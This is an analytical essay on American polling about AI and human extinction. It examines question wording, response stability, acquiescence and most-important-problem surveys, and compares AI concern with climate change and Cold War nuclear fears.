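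If some people never change their answer, the rest answer at random, and both groups spread their answers over the options in the same way, the correlation equals the share who never change. That would mean 64% had a real opinion about AI's impact and 36% were guessing. Annenberg also asked how often people had used AI in the past month, and those answers had a correlation of only 0.66. By the same reasoning, about a third of adults would have no idea how often they use AI, which is hard to believe. More likely, some had changed their habits and others hesitated between "a few times" and "many times". Similar causes must explain part of the instability in opinions, so 36% is probably too high an estimate of the share who were guessing about AI's impact.

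Annenberg didn't ask about extinction. Most people have presumably thought about it less than about AI's effects on the country, so their answers may well be less stable. But the results still count against the view of Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of The Argument, who said in a discussion with Jain that public opinion on AI was still forming and "nothing is stable".

### Building an opinion from what comes to mind

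In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people neither have a settled opinion nor lack one. They carry around a collection of "considerations", which are reasons for leaning one way or the other, and answer a pollster from the few that come to mind. He called this the Receive-Accept-Sample model. Applied to Quinnipiac's question about human survival, it works as follows:

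1. People receive messages about AI from the news, friends and films. Those who pay more attention receive more of them.
2. They accept most of what they receive. They reject a message that conflicts with their values only if they know enough to notice the conflict, and knowing which party is behind it usually helps. About half of adults agree with neither party on AI, so many will accept both a researcher's warning and an executive's reassurance.
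3. When the pollster calls, they sample from these considerations. Recent ones come to mind most easily, as do any that the question itself suggests.
4. They average whatever came to mind and choose the answer that fits best.

In the simplest version, someone who has accepted *A* alarming and *R* reassuring considerations, all equally easy to recall, answers from one of them at random. The probability of an alarmed answer is then

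$$P = \frac{A}{A+R}$$

A dental hygienist, for example, might have seen a headline about a researcher quitting an AI company and remember a film about killer robots. She also finds her chatbot useful, has a brother-in-law who calls it all hype, and recalls that the year 2000 computer bug came to nothing. With two alarming considerations and three reassuring ones, she has a 40% chance of saying she is concerned. If the words "threaten human survival" add another alarming consideration, the chance rises to 50%. When a pollster asks her to name the country's most important problem, she thinks about what is wrong with the country, and AI doesn't come to mind. Under Zaller's model, the same person can therefore sincerely agree that AI threatens human survival and still rank it low.

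Under the question-answering model, changing how a question presents an issue should change people's answers. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller 1990) tested this in a 1989 survey and found that answers changed in two of four issue areas. Zaller also expected people to answer more consistently when the question gave them a way of looking at the issue, but found only modest support for that.

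An October 2025 study of AI opinion fits the model better but is a weaker test of it. In Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a research company asked 500 American adults whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Among people who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

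Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. That goes too far, because the company did not assign anyone to think about society or about themselves. People who already dislike AI may think of job losses more quickly, or may mention them afterward to justify their answers. The company was also promoting its own interviewing method. A proper test would randomly assign half the sample to consider effects on society before answering, and the other half to consider effects on themselves.

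Zaller later wrote that the core of the model remained sound, but that his book had exaggerated the importance of the opinions it explains, which people pick up from political elites and repeat in surveys. He thought it had neglected opinions that elites can't easily shape and that people may not be able to put into words for a pollster. A vague dread of AI could be one of these. If so, open-ended questions would miss some of it, and people could use an extinction statement to express something they already felt.

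### YouGov's second attempt

In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. It found that 46% were concerned, 19% very and 27% somewhat. Earlier in the poll, respondents had answered one question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about a six-month pause in AI development. The pause question quoted the fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" in that spring's open letter.

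After criticism in the media and on social media, YouGov redesigned the poll and put it to 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11. It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the question about the pause after those about extinction. YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about this, whatever the cause. It then asked about nine possible causes, including AI. People could call each cause "impossible", and YouGov asked those who didn't how concerned they were about it.

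Again, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI (18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned). Only 10% said it was impossible for AI to end humanity.

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat concerned (%) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 |
| World war | 66 |
| Pandemic | 53 |
| Climate change | 52 |
| Artificial intelligence | 46 |
| Act of God | 42 |
| Asteroid impact | 37 |
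| Global inability to have children | 31 |
| Alien invasion | 25 |
| Any cause (asked earlier) | 43 |

The result is good evidence against simple priming, the idea that people said they were concerned because they had just answered an alarming question. YouGov removed the two questions most likely to have had this effect, and concern did not fall. With 1,000 respondents, YouGov would probably have detected a drop of more than about three points.

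Comparing the two YouGov polls would not have detected changes whose effects canceled out. The chance to answer "impossible" may have lowered concern, while opening the interview with the end of humanity may have raised it. YouGov made all the changes at once and did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions, so nobody can separate the effects. Both polls also came soon after the open letter, so news about it may have raised concern in each. YouGov also still named AI as a possible cause of extinction before respondents could mention it themselves.

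People who are concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that the human race will end. Yet only 43% of the sample said they were concerned about human extinction in general, while later in the interview 46% said they were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. The gap for AI is small, but the gap for nuclear weapons means that at least 23% of the sample expressed concern about extinction from nuclear weapons after not doing so on the general question. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

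Zaller's model, in which people answer from the considerations that come to mind, explains this agreement well. "The end of the human race" brings few considerations to mind, whereas "nuclear weapons" may bring up Hiroshima, the war in Ukraine and many films. People may also have grown more concerned during the interview simply because they had spent several minutes thinking about extinction. Under either explanation, the pollster's questions produced some of the concern.

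People distinguished sharply between the threats, since more than twice as many were concerned about nuclear weapons as about aliens. The 25% for an alien invasion is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the whole poll. People also seem to have meant what they said about aliens, as 25% called an invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

Of people who never used AI tools, 37% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. The two groups hardly differed on nuclear weapons (69% and 70%). If concern came mainly from people who knew nothing about AI, those who never used it should have been more concerned. Smith describes a Gallup poll from the 1970s that did find more concern among the less informed. Of the people who considered a balanced federal budget very important, 65% knew that the budget was not balanced,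 compared with 85% of those who did not consider it important.

Age may explain part of the difference between users and non-users of AI. Younger people probably used AI more, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about it, twice the share among those 65 and older. People can also use a chatbot without knowing the arguments about extinction.

### Changing the wording of the pause question

In the second poll, YouGov also tested whether its wording had inflated support for a pause, this time assigning respondents to different versions of the question at random. A third read a version with no arguments. Another third read the original question, which included the technology leaders' fears. The rest read those fears along with critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and that AI research could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

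| Poll and wording | Support a six-month pause (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First poll, original wording | 69 | 13 |
| Second poll, no arguments | 57 | 22 |
| Second poll, original wording | 61 | 19 |
| Second poll, arguments from both sides | 60 | 20 |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But each group had only about 333 people, so only a difference of more than about 7.5 points between two groups would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. The test therefore rules out a large effect but not a moderate one.

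A bigger change occurred where YouGov kept the original wording. Support fell eight points between the polls, more than chance would readily explain. YouGov suggests that support was higher in the first poll because it took place shortly after the letter came out. Moving the question may also have mattered, because in the second poll people reached it after considering nuclear war, pandemics and other ways humanity could end.

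The longer descriptions of AI dangers in Clearer Thinking's 2025 experiment also had little effect. So adding a few sentences of argument to a survey seems to change answers about AI much less than naming a threat or changing the answer options. Zaller's model is consistent with this if most people have already heard the arguments, but the pollster's wording would then matter less than the dental hygienist example suggests.

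### Saying yes whatever the statement

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. People may do it to be polite, to get through the interview faster, or because finding a reason to agree takes less effort than finding an objection. Schuman and Presser measured it in the 1970s by giving random groups different versions of the same question. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Among people asked to choose between the two, only 46% blamed individuals, so the agree/disagree format added about 14 points.

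Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority may be inflated in this way, because pollsters asked people whether they agreed with it. Subtracting 14 points from the 59% agreement that Rethink Priorities found in 2023 would leave 45%, which is still more than the 26% who disagreed but no longer a majority. Rethink Priorities got nearly the same result when it asked whether people supported the statement, but that doesn't rule out the effect, because someone inclined to agree would say yes to both questions.

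Acquiescence can also make the public look friendlier to AI. Second Raven's respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a favorable statement, so acquiescence may have inflated its 50% figure.

Most of the highest figures come from questions about how concerned people are or how likely they think an outcome is, not whether they agree with a statement. Some people may still prefer the answer that sounds most like yes. In YouGov's redesigned poll, only 10% were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, and 17% were concerned about none. So at most 10% could have said they were concerned regardless of the threat, and some of them may really have been worried about all nine. The poll can't rule out a weaker tendency to choose concern only when undecided.

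The age pattern also suggests that people were paying attention to what pollsters asked. Adults under 30 were far more concerned than the oldest group about AI ending humanity. Yet *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that in Rethink Priorities' poll, those aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree that reducing the risk should be a global priority. If a habit of saying yes explained the results, the same age groups should have scored high on both questions.

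### Two percent or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how the answer format affects estimates of extinction risk. In an online survey, it asked 912 college graduates for the probability of various disasters by 2100. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the institute then went back to the same people and showed them events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president. It then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction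 from AI.

The estimate for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With about 8 billion people in the world, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government should treat the first risk as an emergency and could reasonably ignore the second.

The institute changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Format alone may have had some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone trying to express the same mild worry in both formats would then choose a smaller probability for "1 in X". But this seems unlikely to make an estimate more than half a million times smaller.

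The examples probably account for most of the effect on people's answers. When the institute removed the least likely ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger suggests that people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or that they may have wanted to say "very unlikely" and used whichever number seemed to mean that.

Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The true chance of extinction from AI is unknown, so nobody can tell whether the examples made people's estimates of it more accurate or only smaller.

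The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, a much smaller change than in the medians themselves. Dividing medians is a crude method, but it suggests that people had some sense of how AI compares with other dangers and almost none of how large any of the probabilities were. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was similar in that respect. She told The New York Times that she was an optimist about extinction from AI, then put the chance at about 15%.

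So the percentages people give should not be used to infer what they believe when they say they are concerned. But the test doesn't show that their concern is empty. A person can be sure that a danger is real and more serious than an asteroid without being able to tell a 2% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

### Real opinions that people don't consider important

In research on American elections during the 1980s, the social psychologist Jon Krosnick found that people's attitudes on issues they considered personally important were more stable over time and had a stronger influence on which candidate they preferred. On a given issue, only a small part of the public usually cared that much. Everyone else could hold a sincere opinion that had little effect on their vote.

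If this explanation is right, people should give fairly consistent answers about AI but ignore it when they rank issues. The evidence fits both predictions. Annenberg's respondents answered questions on AI's impact about as consistently as questions on their own use of it. In The Argument's poll, most voters who said extinction was likely did not put AI in their top two issues.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who really believe in the danger might still give it little priority because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find little in stories about extinction that they can connect to their own lives. A nearby data center is much easier to connect to their lives. Between Annenberg's two surveys, strong opposition to building one nearby rose from 31% to 44%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. Opposition to data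 centers may have other causes, but the rise shows that people can come to feel more strongly about an AI issue within months without the public becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

The steadiness of YouGov's 46% does not necessarily mean that people's concern was strong. Krosnick and Schuman analyzed a large set of survey experiments, expecting people whose attitudes were important to them to resist changes in question wording. But most kinds of change affected these people about as much as everyone else. If strong attitudes are not especially resistant, then resistance to a change in wording is poor evidence of strength.

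### How much of the 73% each explanation could account for

Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest figure for concern about human survival. Random answers can't explain it, because they would have pulled the total toward 50%. Judging by YouGov's list of nine threats, people who say they are concerned about any threat they are asked about could account for at most about 10 points.

Acquiescence and reasoning from the phrase "the end of humanity" alone should raise concern about any threat to human survival, including aliens. Only 25% of people in YouGov's poll were concerned about an alien invasion, so these two effects can hardly have added more than 25 points to that result. If they added no more than that to Quinnipiac's result, at least 48% of adults were concerned for reasons that had something to do with AI. However, Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is milder than YouGov's wording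 and might have drawn more concern about aliens too. AI may also sound plausible enough that some undecided people would say they were concerned about it but not about aliens.

Annenberg's survey gives another rough estimate. If 36% of people had no stable view of AI and split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, they would have contributed 18 of the 73 percentage points of agreement, leaving 55. This assumes that answers about extinction are as stable as answers about AI's general impact, which is probably optimistic. A fair guess is that about half of American adults are concerned about AI and human survival and would say so again if polled a few months later.

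For the 35% who told Quinnipiac they were somewhat concerned, Zaller's account seems the most plausible, because people with mixed considerations should often give a mild answer. For most of the 38% who were very concerned, the better explanation is that they rank other issues higher, since very few voters in The Argument's poll both called extinction likely and made AI a top issue.

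## What the most-important-problem question leaves out

If about half of American adults are steadily concerned about AI and human survival, it is puzzling that only about one in a hundred names technology when Gallup asks for the most important problem. This is partly because Gallup asks about "this country" and "today", so a danger that might kill everyone on Earth in twenty years is not an obvious answer.

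### Important issues and current problems

In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003; published in *Electoral Studies* in 2005), Christopher Wlezien argued that the question mixes up how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it currently is. Clean drinking water is important to nearly everyone, but few people would call it a problem when their own tap water is clean.

Wlezien borrowed the mathematics from a standard model of voting, in which people judge politicians issue by issue and give some issues more weight than others. The weight *b* that a person *i* gives to issue *j* is the issue's importance. The size of the problem is the distance between what the person wants, *S*, and what they are getting, *Q*. Multiplying the two gives what Wlezien called an "important problem":

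$$IP_{ij} = b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|^x$$

Large distances can count more than proportionally because of the exponent *x*. The person names the issue with the highest *IP* when asked for the most important problem.

A chemistry teacher might give keeping AI under control a weight of 0.5 and the cost of living a weight of 0.3. Nothing terrible has happened with AI yet, so he rates it 0.1 as a current problem, on a scale from 0 to 1. He rates the cost of living 0.8. With *x* at 1, AI scores 0.05 and the cost of living scores 0.24, so he names the cost of living, even though AI is more important to him. If prices settled and he rated the cost of living 0.1, its score would fall to 0.03, and AI could become his answer without any change in his view of AI.

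To see how much this matters, Wlezien compared Gallup's results for 1973 to 2000 with an index of leading economic indicators and with Americans' net dislike of Russia, a rough measure of the threat from abroad. Together, the two measures explained 73% of the variation in economic answers, nearly 60% of the variation in answers about foreign affairs, and 68% of the variation in all other answers, on subjects such as crime and schools. When the economy got worse, more people named economic problems, and mentions of everything else fell by about the same amount. Changes in how important people considered an issue could account for no more than the remaining variation, some of which is sampling error.

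These percentages are rough. Wlezien had only 28 yearly readings, and the question about Russia ended in 1994, so he reused its last value for the remaining years. Two series can also move together for decades without one causing the other. But the main point holds even if the estimates are off. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, makes the same point, noting that a pandemic can take immigration off voters' minds even though nothing about immigration has changed.

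A low share for AI could therefore come from low importance, from the belief that AI isn't doing much damage yet, or from anger about something else. In September 2026, 30% of Americans named the government, which left a smaller share of answers for every other subject. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because 3% of people named healthcare and 4% named racism despite the same complaints about government.

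Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not solve this. *Distinguishing Between Most Important Problems and Issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared the two wordings using British data and found "strikingly similar" answers. The "issue" wording may come slightly closer to measuring importance, but Jennings and Wlezien found that it, too, mostly measures what people see as a problem at the time. They concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

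In *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, Johns (2010) points out that people can take the question to mean the issue at the top of the national agenda, so they may not be describing their own priorities. In the 2005 British election, people often named issues that were prominent in the campaign without being especially well informed about them. Similarly, an American who hears politicians argue about prices every evening might name prices as the country's most important problem but worry more about AI.

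Letting people rate each issue separately has the opposite weakness. Wlezien found that ratings from "very important" to "not important at all" barely distinguish one issue from another, because people call so many of them important. PoliSciData's *Most Important Problems Fall Short of Policy Preferences* describes a later study that compared answers to the open question with the government spending that Americans and Britons wanted, and found a poor match. So people may want the government to do more about AI without naming it as the most important problem.

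### How concern can rise without more mentions

Suppose 1,000 people score every issue from 0 to 10 for how serious a problem it is. Everyone gives the cost of living 8, their highest score, and gives AI 4. A year later, everyone gives AI 6, and the other scores stay the same. A pollster who asked about AI directly would find that its average score had risen by half. But a pollster who asked for the most important problem would hear "the cost of living" from all 1,000 people in both years. Because of this floor effect, mentions of AI stay at zero until its score passes 8.

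The example is extreme because everyone agrees. In reality, some people would already score AI close to their top issue, and a general rise would push them over the line. Suppose the gap between a person's top issue and AI follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *g* and standard deviation *σ*. The share who name AI is then the share whose gap is below zero:

$$\text{share naming AI} = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)$$

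Here Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The table shows how many people out of 1,000 would name AI as the average gap shrinks.

| Average gap between top issue and AI | People fairly similar (*σ* = 1) | People more varied (*σ* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0 | 4 |
| 3 points | 1 | 23 |
| 2 points | 23 | 91 |

Gallup's technology category stayed at 1% or less, which means at most about 15 people in 1,000. If people's views vary a lot, a two-point rise in AI's score would have brought the share to about 9%, which Gallup could not have missed. If their views vary less, a one-point rise would not have shown up, and a two-point rise would have brought the share only to 2%. The lack of change is therefore fairly good evidence against a large, general rise in the priority people give AI, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

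Mentions can also rise quickly once an issue nears the top of people's priorities. In the more varied group, an increase of only about 1.7 points in AI's average score would raise mentions from 1% to the 11.7% that Metaculus forecasters expect in January 2028.

### What a list of answers changes

In 1987, Howard Schuman and the sociologist Jacqueline Scott published an experiment in the journal *Science* that compared open and closed versions of the question. They asked one random group the usual open question. They asked the other group the same question but listed four problems that hardly anyone names: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. The second group could also name a different problem. In the first group, 2.4% named one of the four, compared with 60% in the second, about half of whom chose the public schools.

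Most of the 60% would presumably have named unemployment or something similar if it had been on the list. They could have named it anyway, but people tend to accept the options a pollster gives them. This result suggests that the closed question is the misleading one.

Schuman and Scott also found a case in which the open question probably misled. They asked people to name the most important national or world event or change of the previous 50 years. Fewer than 2% named the invention of the computer in their own words, but about 30% chose it from a short list. Apparently it had not occurred to most people that an invention could count as an "event or change". Similarly, someone may take "problem facing this country" to mean something politicians have done badly, and never consider a technology.

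But only 1% or 2% of voters chose AI as the biggest issue when Echelon Insights and Puck listed it with the major issues. If people simply failed to think of AI, this reminder should have led more of them to choose it. Schuman and Scott's list had such a large effect because, unlike these lists, it left out the economy.

### Asking about the world and the future

In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested whether the words "this country" and "today" made the most-important-problem question understate concern about global warming. In September 2009, they randomly assigned 906 American adults from a probability sample to answer one of four open-ended questions at the start of an online survey. They counted the first problem each person mentioned.

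| Question asked | Economy or unemployment (%) | Global warming or the environment (%) | Terrorism (%) | Nuclear weapons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nothing is done to stop it | 10 | 25 | 10 | 2 |

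The environment went from near the bottom to first place. Two months later, Yeager and colleagues repeated the test by telephone with 1,005 adults, using only the first and last wordings. Mentions of the environment rose from 2% with the first wording to 21% with the last, and mentions of the economy fell from 54% to 16%.

A third experiment, in October 2009, separated the effects of the changes by testing 12 wordings on 3,486 people from an opt-in panel. The table shows how often people mentioned global warming or the environment for the six wordings that asked about the most "important" problem.

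| | Today (%) | In the future (%) | In the future if nothing is done to stop it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the country | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Facing the world | 6 | 19 | 21 |

Across all 12 versions, asking about the world instead of the country added an estimated 10 percentage points, and asking about the future added 6. Yeager and colleagues included the phrase "if nothing is done to stop it" because they thought some people might not name a grave problem if they expected society to solve it. The phrase added only 2 points, so that expectation seems to have been a minor factor. Asking for the most "serious" problem instead of the most "important" one made no clear difference.

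Each change had about the same proportional effect whatever the rest of the question said, so the effects can be multiplied. The odds of mentioning the environment (the number who mention it divided by the number who don't) rose by a factor of 4.38 for the world, 3.20 for the future and 1.42 for the last phrase:

$$4.38 \times 3.20 \times 1.42 \approx 19.9$$

Multiplying the odds for a 1% share by 19.9 gives a share of about 17%. That is close to the 21% in the experiment, given that the 1% is rounded. If the same factor applied to technology, its 1% in Gallup's September 2026 poll would also become about 17%.

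There is little reason to expect it to apply, because other dangers gained much less than the environment did. Nuclear weapons could end civilization, yet only 2% or 3% named them under the final wording in the first two experiments. Only 1% named disease. The new question mainly increased mentions of a danger that many people already regarded as the great problem of the future.

The new question also measures something different because it excludes today's problems, so people can name the climate without passing over their rent or medical bills. Someone could sincerely call global warming the worst long-term danger and still oppose paying anything to reduce it, but 76% of respondents in the telephone survey wanted the government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such future problems. Of those who did, 24% named the environment, compared with 11% of the others. Yeager and colleagues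 recommended asking both questions and did not call the traditional one flawed.

### A version for AI

A similar experiment on AI could use the same four wordings. The pollster would assign them at random and ask the question first, before anything else could bring AI to mind. The pollster would also need to code AI separately from other technology and divide the AI answers into jobs, misuse, loss of control and extinction. Otherwise, a rise from 1% to 10% might only mean that many people expect AI to cause unemployment.

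The groups would also have to be larger than the 211 to 237 people in the first of the 2009 experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, a pollster would need about 770 people for each wording. Smaller groups would be enough to detect a change as large as the one for global warming.

If the share of people naming AI rose to 15% or 20%, the traditional question would be missing a widespread belief that AI is one of the main dangers ahead. A rise to 2% or 3%, like the one for nuclear weapons, would suggest that people rarely think of AI as a leading danger even when thinking about the world's future.

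Two polls give some indication of how many people would name AI as the most serious future problem, but they don't settle it. When AP-NORC asked for up to five problems facing the country and the world, in a question about the government's work in 2026, only 3% named technology. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked directly for causes of human extinction, 24% named AI. A question about the most serious future problem would fall between those two, since it directs people to the future without mentioning extinction.

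Since 2000, Gallup has used a simpler question about the most important problem facing the nation 25 years from now. Yeager and colleagues report that people mention the environment more often and the economy less often than they do in response to the usual question. But the question still covers only the nation, and in the 2009 experiments, changing the wording from the country to the world had the largest effect.

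### Climate change: widespread worry and 1%

The environment is still near the bottom of Gallup's table. In 2026, 1% of adults named "Environment/Pollution/Climate change" as the most important problem in every month from April to September, and under 0.5% did in March. Yet *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (Jones, 2026) reports that 44% of adults worried "a great deal" about climate change in March, close to the record 46% in 2020. Gallup apparently asked the same 1,000 people both questions, since both sets of interviews began on March 2. If so, about 440 of them worried a great deal about climate change, and fewer than five named anything environmental as the most important problem.

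UPI (2026) reports that majorities in that survey worried at least a fair amount about every environmental issue Gallup listed. These issues included the environmental impact of AI data centers, which 46% worried about a great deal, a slightly larger share than for climate change.

In other polls on climate change, as in polls on AI, the share falls as the question gets stricter. Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026) found that 39% called climate change a very big problem for the country in April 2026. Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues* found that 14.5% ranked it among their top three issues from a list in 2026. Few people would conclude from Gallup's 1% that Americans don't care about the climate, so the same figure for technology can't show that they don't care about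 AI.

In 2024, 26.4% had put climate change in their top three, so the share fell by almost half while worry stayed near its record. Research!America seems to have changed its list in between, which may account for some of the drop. But if Wlezien is right, this kind of fall should happen when other problems become more pressing.

Climate change and AI look less alike when people can name more than one problem in their own words. When AP-NORC allowed five answers, 12% mentioned the environment and 3% mentioned technology. The gap was much smaller in July 2026, when Puck had voters choose only two issues from a list and 6% chose the environment and 4% chose AI. AI seems to trail climate change mainly when people have to think of the issue themselves. People have had decades to come to see climate change as a political issue, and many can connect it with a recent flood or fire.

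Concern about the climate is also concentrated among Democrats. In Gallup's March survey, a majority of them worried a great deal about it, compared with only 6% of Republicans. A voter who cares most about the climate therefore knows which party to support, while half the public agrees with neither party on AI. This may help explain why more people mention the climate when a poll lets them give several answers.

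### Nuclear war: a threat people did name

In the 1980s, a high share of people named a danger to humanity's survival when Gallup asked its most-important-problem question. The figures in the table come from *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, a table of Gallup results in the yearbook Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics. People could name up to three problems.

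| Poll | Fear of war, nuclear war or international tensions (%) | International problems, foreign affairs (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3 | 2 | 61 |
| April 1983 | 11 | 2 | 54 |
| October 1983 | 14 | 7 | 41 |
| February 1984 | 11 | 11 | 29 |
| January 1985 | 27 | – | 20 |
| July 1986 | 22 | – | 23 |
| April 1987 | 23 | – | 13 |
| September 1988 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| May 1989 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
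| November 1989 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The jump to 27% in January 1985 is probably exaggerated. The yearbook gives no separate figure for international problems in that poll, so Gallup may have merged the two categories. Together, the two categories come to at most 5% in October 1982, 21% in October 1983 and 22% in February 1984, so most of the rise had probably happened by the end of 1983.

Mentions of war rose partly because unemployment became less of a problem, so more people could name something else. But 11% already named fear of war in April 1983, when 54% still named unemployment. A threat to survival could get many mentions even when a painful everyday problem dominated the answers. The category also includes people who feared a conventional war or just disliked the tension with Moscow, so the share thinking of the end of humanity must have been smaller.

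Most Americans weren't preoccupied with nuclear war even then. The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found a gap much like the one for AI. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Americans reported fear when researchers asked, but they seldom thought about the subject otherwise, and most did nothing about it. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who went on with her normal life despite a one-in-three chance of dying from it.

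Americans in the mid-1980s seem to have pushed the thought of nuclear war aside, but at least a tenth of them still named war or international tensions when Gallup asked about the most important problem. This makes it harder to explain the low share for AI by saying that people avoid thinking about extinction.

But nuclear war fit Gallup's question much better than AI does. The Soviet Union had missiles aimed at American cities, so the danger faced "this country" and existed "today", and presidents were negotiating over it. People who fear extinction from AI mostly fear systems that companies haven't built yet. Gallup's results have long reflected more immediate dangers. War and the threat of war came first in 1954, according to Gallup's *Public Opinion on the "4s" Through Recent History* (2014). In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Gallup found that 37% named terrorism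 and another 13% named fear of war or feelings of fear.

Mentions of a problem can also fall sharply while worry about it persists, as happened at the end of the 1980s. *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*, another table in the yearbook, shows that 58% of the class of 1987 worried often or sometimes about nuclear war, compared with 52% of the class of 1989. Over about the same period, the share of adults who named fear of war to Gallup dropped from 23% to 2%. Teenagers and adults may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain such different trends.

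Nuclear war is now in much the same position as AI. In 2022 the United Nations warned that nuclear danger was at its greatest since the height of the Cold War (quoted in Kause and colleagues, 2026). In YouGov's 2025 poll, more Americans chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction than chose any other. But when Gallup asked about the most important problem in September 2026, only 2% named war in general or fear of war, and 7% named the war in the Middle East.

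Fear of war rose in 1983 without any nuclear attack, so a danger doesn't have to cause a disaster before people name it. But heavy news coverage may not be enough. Studies in Fiske's review found that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that aired in November 1983, got people thinking about the subject for only a few weeks. In a master's thesis on that period, Powell writes that nuclear war seemed no more imminent to the public afterward than before. Warnings about AI made headlines in September 2026, but Gallup's poll for that month began on September 1, probably too early to show whether they had any effect.

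## What rose in 2025 when the same questions were repeated

Few pollsters have asked Americans the same question about AI often enough to show how opinion has changed. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* calls long-run, comparable data rare because most surveys capture a single moment. Comparing answers to different questions can be badly misleading. In Yahoo/YouGov's poll, 53% called the destruction of humanity likely, and about seven months later, 27% called extinction likely in The Argument's poll. Treating those results as a trend would wrongly suggest that belief had halved.

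YouGov has the best series of polls on extinction. In April 2023, it asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth (YouGov, 2023). It has repeated the question several times since, changing only "AI" to "artificial intelligence (AI)".

### Concern about the end of the human race, 2023 to 2026

| Dates of poll | Sample | Very concerned (%) | Somewhat concerned (%) | Total concerned (%) | Not sure (%) |
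|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19 | 27 | 46 | 13 |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18 | 25 | 43 | 11 |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36 | – |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14 | 23 | 37 | 15 |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16 | 27 | 43 | – |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18 | 27 | 45 | 18 |

Concern fell by seven points between November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and December 2024 (Nanji, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). It then rose by six points between March and June 2025, returning to exactly its November 2023 level. By April 2026 it was within a point of the first reading (YouGov, *AI*, 2026).

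Whether concern has grown depends on the starting month. Trippenbach and colleagues, writing in November 2025, saw no growth in fear of catastrophe, and comparing June 2025 with 2023 is consistent with that. A comparison starting in December 2024 shows a clear increase, and only this one concerns the 2025 rise.

The total also doesn't show movement between being unconcerned and being unsure. The share who were not very or not at all concerned was 40% in April 2023, 47% that November, 49% in March 2025 and 38% in April 2026. Between the last two polls, the unconcerned share fell 11 points, while the concerned share rose only eight. Excluding people who were unsure, 43% were concerned in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026, about the same as the 53% in April 2023.

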